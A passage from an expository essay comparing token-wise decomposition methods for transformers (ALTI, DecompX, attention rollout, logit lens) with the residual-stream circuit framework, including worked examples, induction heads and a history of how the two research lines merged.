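| Layer 2 head | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Layer 1 head, then layer 2 head | −1.5 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| Total | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The earlier methods recover different parts of this table:

| Method | Paths it separates | Paths it merges | Numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based analysis of each layer | Layer 1 head | Layer 2 head with the pair | Lengths of 2 and 1, then 1.5 and 1 |
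| The four terms for BERT | Direct | All paths through attention | 1 and 0.5 |
| Logit | Direct | All attention paths from one position | 1, then 0.5 for "cat" and 0 for "sat" |
| One vector per token, as in DecompX | None | All paths from one word | 0 for "cat", 1.5 for "sat" |
| Attention rollout | None | All paths from one word, without the matrices | 44% for "cat", 56% for "sat" |
| Logit lens | None | All paths up to a layer | 1, 4, 1.5 |

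DecompX gives the correct total for each word, but the total of zero for "cat" doesn't show that layer 1 adds 2 and layer 2 subtracts it. Zero may be the right answer for explaining the prediction, but someone who wants to know how the network works would want to see both steps.

Rollout comes surprisingly close to the path expansion. With A¹ and A² as the two layers' attention weights, its product is

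    (0.5 A² + 0.5 I)(0.5 A¹ + 0.5 I) = ¼ (I + A¹ + A² + A² A¹)

These are the same four kinds of path, so Abnar and Zuidema had already described attention as a sum over paths in 2020. But rollout leaves out every matrix M and gives each kind of path a quarter of the total weight in advance. It can't account for the layer 2 head's subtraction, so it gives "cat" 44 percent instead of zero.

Elhage and colleagues also measured which paths matter in a trained two-layer model. They recorded its attention weights and kept them fixed in all later runs. In the first of these, they saved every head's output but added none of them to the stream, which left only the direct path. Adding the saved outputs in the next run brought in the paths through one head. Each further run allows one more head per path, and the drop in the model's error shows how much the new paths help. In their model, pairs of heads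 made little difference, and the single heads in layer 2 mattered most. They suspect that pairs matter more in larger models. The token-wise methods could not have produced these measurements because they merge the paths before scoring them.

### Why a head attends where it does

The path expansion above still treats the attention weights as given. Elhage and colleagues go further by expanding the scores from which the softmax computes them. Leaving out the bias and the division by √d′, the score of position j for position i is

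    sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, which Elhage and colleagues call the query-key (QK) circuit. In layer 2, xᵢ and xⱼ are each a sum of an embedding and 12 head outputs, so the score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. A large term shows which earlier head helped direct the later head's attention, and whether it did so through the query or the key.

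This led them to explain what they call induction heads. Suppose a text contains "Anna Weber left early" and later "Anna" again. An induction head at the second "Anna" attends to "Weber" and raises its logit, because "Weber" followed "Anna" before. This takes two layers:

1. A layer 1 head at "Weber" attends to the previous token and adds information about "Anna" to the vector at "Weber".
2. In layer 2, the query from the second "Anna" matches that information in the key at "Weber".
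3. The head's OV circuit copies "Weber" to the current position, which raises the logit of "Weber".

A token-wise decomposition with frozen weights attributes the increase mainly to the word "Weber", which correctly describes what the head moved. But it gives little or no credit to the first "Anna", although the head would not have attended to "Weber" without it. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradients can miss the first "Anna" too, because the softmax hardly responds to small changes when a head already puts almost all its attention on one token.

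One test of the explanation used random sequences of tokens that repeated three times. The induction heads still found the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence, even though such text looks nothing like ordinary language. Another test used the eigenvalues of the two circuits. A matrix that copies or matches tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads had strongly positive ones in both circuits. This is weaker evidence, since a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it reads.

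After publication, the team found a programming error that affected the diagram of which heads in the two layers interact. The corrected diagram confirms the role of the head that attends to the previous token, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The original account missed this second dependence.

### Reading the weights without a text

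A decomposition uses attention weights and normalization scales from a particular text, so its results describe that text, while the matrices in the path expansion are the same for every text. Elhage and colleagues multiply the embedding matrix, Mₕ and W_U to get a table showing how much attending to a given token raises or lowers each token's logit. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. A similar table for the QK circuit shows which tokens attend to which.

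These tables showed that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied tokens, judging by the same eigenvalue test. They also explained a type of error. Suppose a head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither table contains the whole combination. The head must therefore also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". A decomposition of a correct sentence would credit "keep" with raising "mind", but would not show that the same weights produce this error.

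Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the weights in f, but they measured how much f stretches vectors and didn't relate it to particular words. They could have done so with their equation just by multiplying f by an output matrix.

The approach is hard to extend to large models. A 12-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. Feed-forward networks are a more serious obstacle, because an analyst can't multiply weights through their activation functions. Elhage and colleagues could expand both the input to a feed-forward unit and the last feed-forward network's effect on the logits into paths, but not the activation function between them. They call their limited understanding of feed-forward networks a major weakness.

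The token-wise methods went further on this point. DecompX and the 2023 integrated-gradients method carry contributions through the activation function with multipliers such as g(s)/s. These multipliers depend on the text, so a method that uses them can't produce one table for all texts. The token-wise methods work on one input at a time partly because they cover the whole network.

### BERT's normalizations and the choice of score

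The two lines of work also tend to study models that place layer normalization differently. Most of the decomposition papers studied post-LN encoders such as BERT, where the repeated rescaling makes it harder to think of the running sum as a channel shared by many components.

But virtual weights are possible in BERT too. Between the attention output of layer 1 and the attention input of layer 12 lie 22 normalizations. Apart from their scales and biases, these are fixed linear operations, so the virtual weights between the two layers are

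    W_O · (a fixed matrix) · W_V / (σ₁ σ₂ … σ₂₂)

Only the scales depend on the text, and they combine into a single number. An analyst could therefore have studied how BERT's heads respond to one another directly from the weights, although some of the interaction would still have passed through the feed-forward networks. The architecture made this analysis less obvious, but that doesn't explain why nobody in this line of work tried it.

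The residual-stream view also raises a question about ALTI's score. Elhage and colleagues observe that the stream has no privileged basis, which means that an analyst could rotate it, together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, without changing any of the model's outputs. The individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no meaning of their own. An L1 distance adds up individual coordinates, so rotating the vectors can change the score. Take three pieces that add up to the output (3, 0), and rotate everything by 45 degrees:

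| Piece | ALTI before | Piece after rotation | ALTI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0% | (0, 1.41) | 33% |
| (1, −1) | 0% | (1.41, 0) | 33% |
| (1, 0) | 100% | (0.71, 0.71) | 33% |

The Euclidean norm and the μ score of Mickus and colleagues don't change when the residual stream is rotated, but the L1 distance does. In BERT, the layer-normalization gains multiply individual coordinates of the residual stream itself, so the coordinates have some meaning, and Ferrando and colleagues had good reason to guard against extreme ones. In GPT-2, the gains affect only each component's input, and an analyst can merge them into the next weight matrix. The L1 distance is therefore harder to justify in ALTI-Logit, which applies it to GPT-2, although this doesn't show that it performs worse there.

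### Dates and reference lists

Kobayashi and colleagues published their norm-based analysis in April 2020, four months before the logit lens and 20 months before the framework, which came out on 22 December 2021. Their extension to the residual connection and normalization also came before the framework. Elhage and colleagues cite the 2020 analysis and write that it "also recently introduced" the weighting by value vectors. The wording suggests, but doesn't establish, that the two groups arrived at the idea separately.

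"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" presents its contribution as using the mathematics to reverse-engineer models, not as the mathematics itself. It credits Dong and colleagues with deriving the same paths earlier, while studying how expressive attention networks are, and assumes that other researchers knew many of the remaining observations.

In the other direction, two papers from 2022 include neither the framework nor the logit lens in their reference lists. One is the October 2022 version of the ALTI paper, published ten months after the framework, in which Ferrando and colleagues build on norm-based analysis and rollout instead. The other is by Mickus and colleagues, whose discussion of relevant works also mentions neither. They do cite two papers by Geva and colleagues, who argue that feed-forward networks update the model's distribution over the vocabulary, which is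 close to the idea behind the logit lens.

The vocabulary changed in 2023. That year, the ALTI-Logit paper, which shares authors with the ALTI paper, used the term "residual stream", as did Mickus and Vázquez's study of translation models.

The reference lists are consistent with two lines of work that developed mostly in parallel until 2022, but they can't support a stronger claim, because researchers may have known about the framework without citing it. Anthropic published it on its own website instead of at a conference, which might have made researchers less likely to find or cite it. The additive equations also follow in a few lines from the definition of a transformer, so several groups could easily have derived them independently.

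### How close the decomposition papers came

These papers arguably already contained the essential idea of the residual-stream view, at least in their additive equations. By April 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues had the OV map, the sum over tokens and the sum over heads. In 2022, Mickus and colleagues described each sublayer as adding another vector to a previous sum, which is almost a definition of the residual stream. They also wrote out the complete sum for a post-LN model, including the biases and normalizations that the framework's main equations leave out. The decomposition papers also analyzed models that people used for real tasks, and some extended the decomposition through the feed-forward networks.

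The case against them is that the residual-stream view was productive because it traced connections between components, not because of its equations. A sum of outputs shows what each component added, but understanding an algorithm also requires knowing which later components use each addition, and for what. In induction heads, for example, one head's output determines where another head attends. A list of contributions to the final vector wouldn't reveal this connection, however accurate the numbers were. Mickus and colleagues recognized this gap, writing that their equation "does not fully disentangle computations" and leaving a precise definition of disentangling to future research.

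The later history gives some support to the case against. In a comment from February 2023, Chris Olah listed several follow-up studies, including reproductions of the results on induction heads and a description by Wang and colleagues of a larger circuit of attention heads. Olah co-wrote the framework, so he had an interest in presenting it as fruitful. Besides its mathematics, the framework's success may owe something to the models it covered, since next-token predictors soon became the dominant type, and to the exercises, videos and software that Anthropic published with it.

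The decomposition papers had about half of the residual-stream view. They described how components write to the stream, and for single attention layers they did so first. They were not first to express a whole network's output as a sum, because Mickus and colleagues published their four terms after Elhage and colleagues published their framework. The decomposition papers did not describe how components read from the stream, which required asking a different question but no difficult new mathematics. Ferrando and colleagues wanted to know which words a prediction depended on, and freezing the attention weights was a reasonable simplification for that purpose. Elhage and colleagues say that their work differs from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in its goals.

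In 2021, the residual-stream framework could describe two-layer models without feed-forward networks almost completely, but it offered no way to attribute a BERT classifier's decision to the words in a review. ALTI and DecompX were better suited to that task.

### How the two lines merged

ALTI-Logit was an early combination of these methods with the residual-stream view. In the two-layer example, it gives the correct totals of 0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "sat", partly because the vectors are single numbers. With longer vectors, it only approximately traces contributions back to input words.

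Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) went further in combining the decomposition methods with the residual-stream view. It represents a model's computation as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and whose edges are the operations that connect them, including individual attention heads, feed-forward networks and residual connections. The method works backward from a prediction and keeps only the edges whose contribution, measured by ALTI's proximity score, exceeds a threshold. The graph resembles the circuits that residual-stream researchers study, while the scores come from the decomposition papers.

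Ferrando and Voita's method requires only one run of the model. Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching, in which they replace a component's output with its output on another text and record how the prediction changes. Patching needs many runs and carefully matched texts. Ferrando and Voita could apply their method to any prediction of Llama 2, and they found heads that generally attend to the previous token and others that join the pieces of a word. But their method still reduces each contribution to a non-negative number, so it has the same problem as rollout when paths cancel. It also uses the attention weights without tracing what produced them.

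Teaching materials from the same year reflect the change. The tutorial by Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues still treats the two lines of work separately, but the primer by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describes them in a common notation. It uses the residual stream as the basic picture of the model and presents ALTI and related methods as ways to measure how tokens mix.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 are often hard to assign to one line of work. *DePass* can split by either words or components, so the analyst no longer has to choose between them in advance. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* splits a neuron's input using the expansion that Elhage and colleagues wrote down for a one-layer model, and applies it to deeper models.

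Because Jantsch and colleagues give part of the credit to queries and keys, their method can in principle credit the first "Anna" in the induction example for helping the head find "Weber". The method still produces a score for each token or component, so an analyst would have to examine the QK circuit to learn that the head matched the current word with the one before "Weber".
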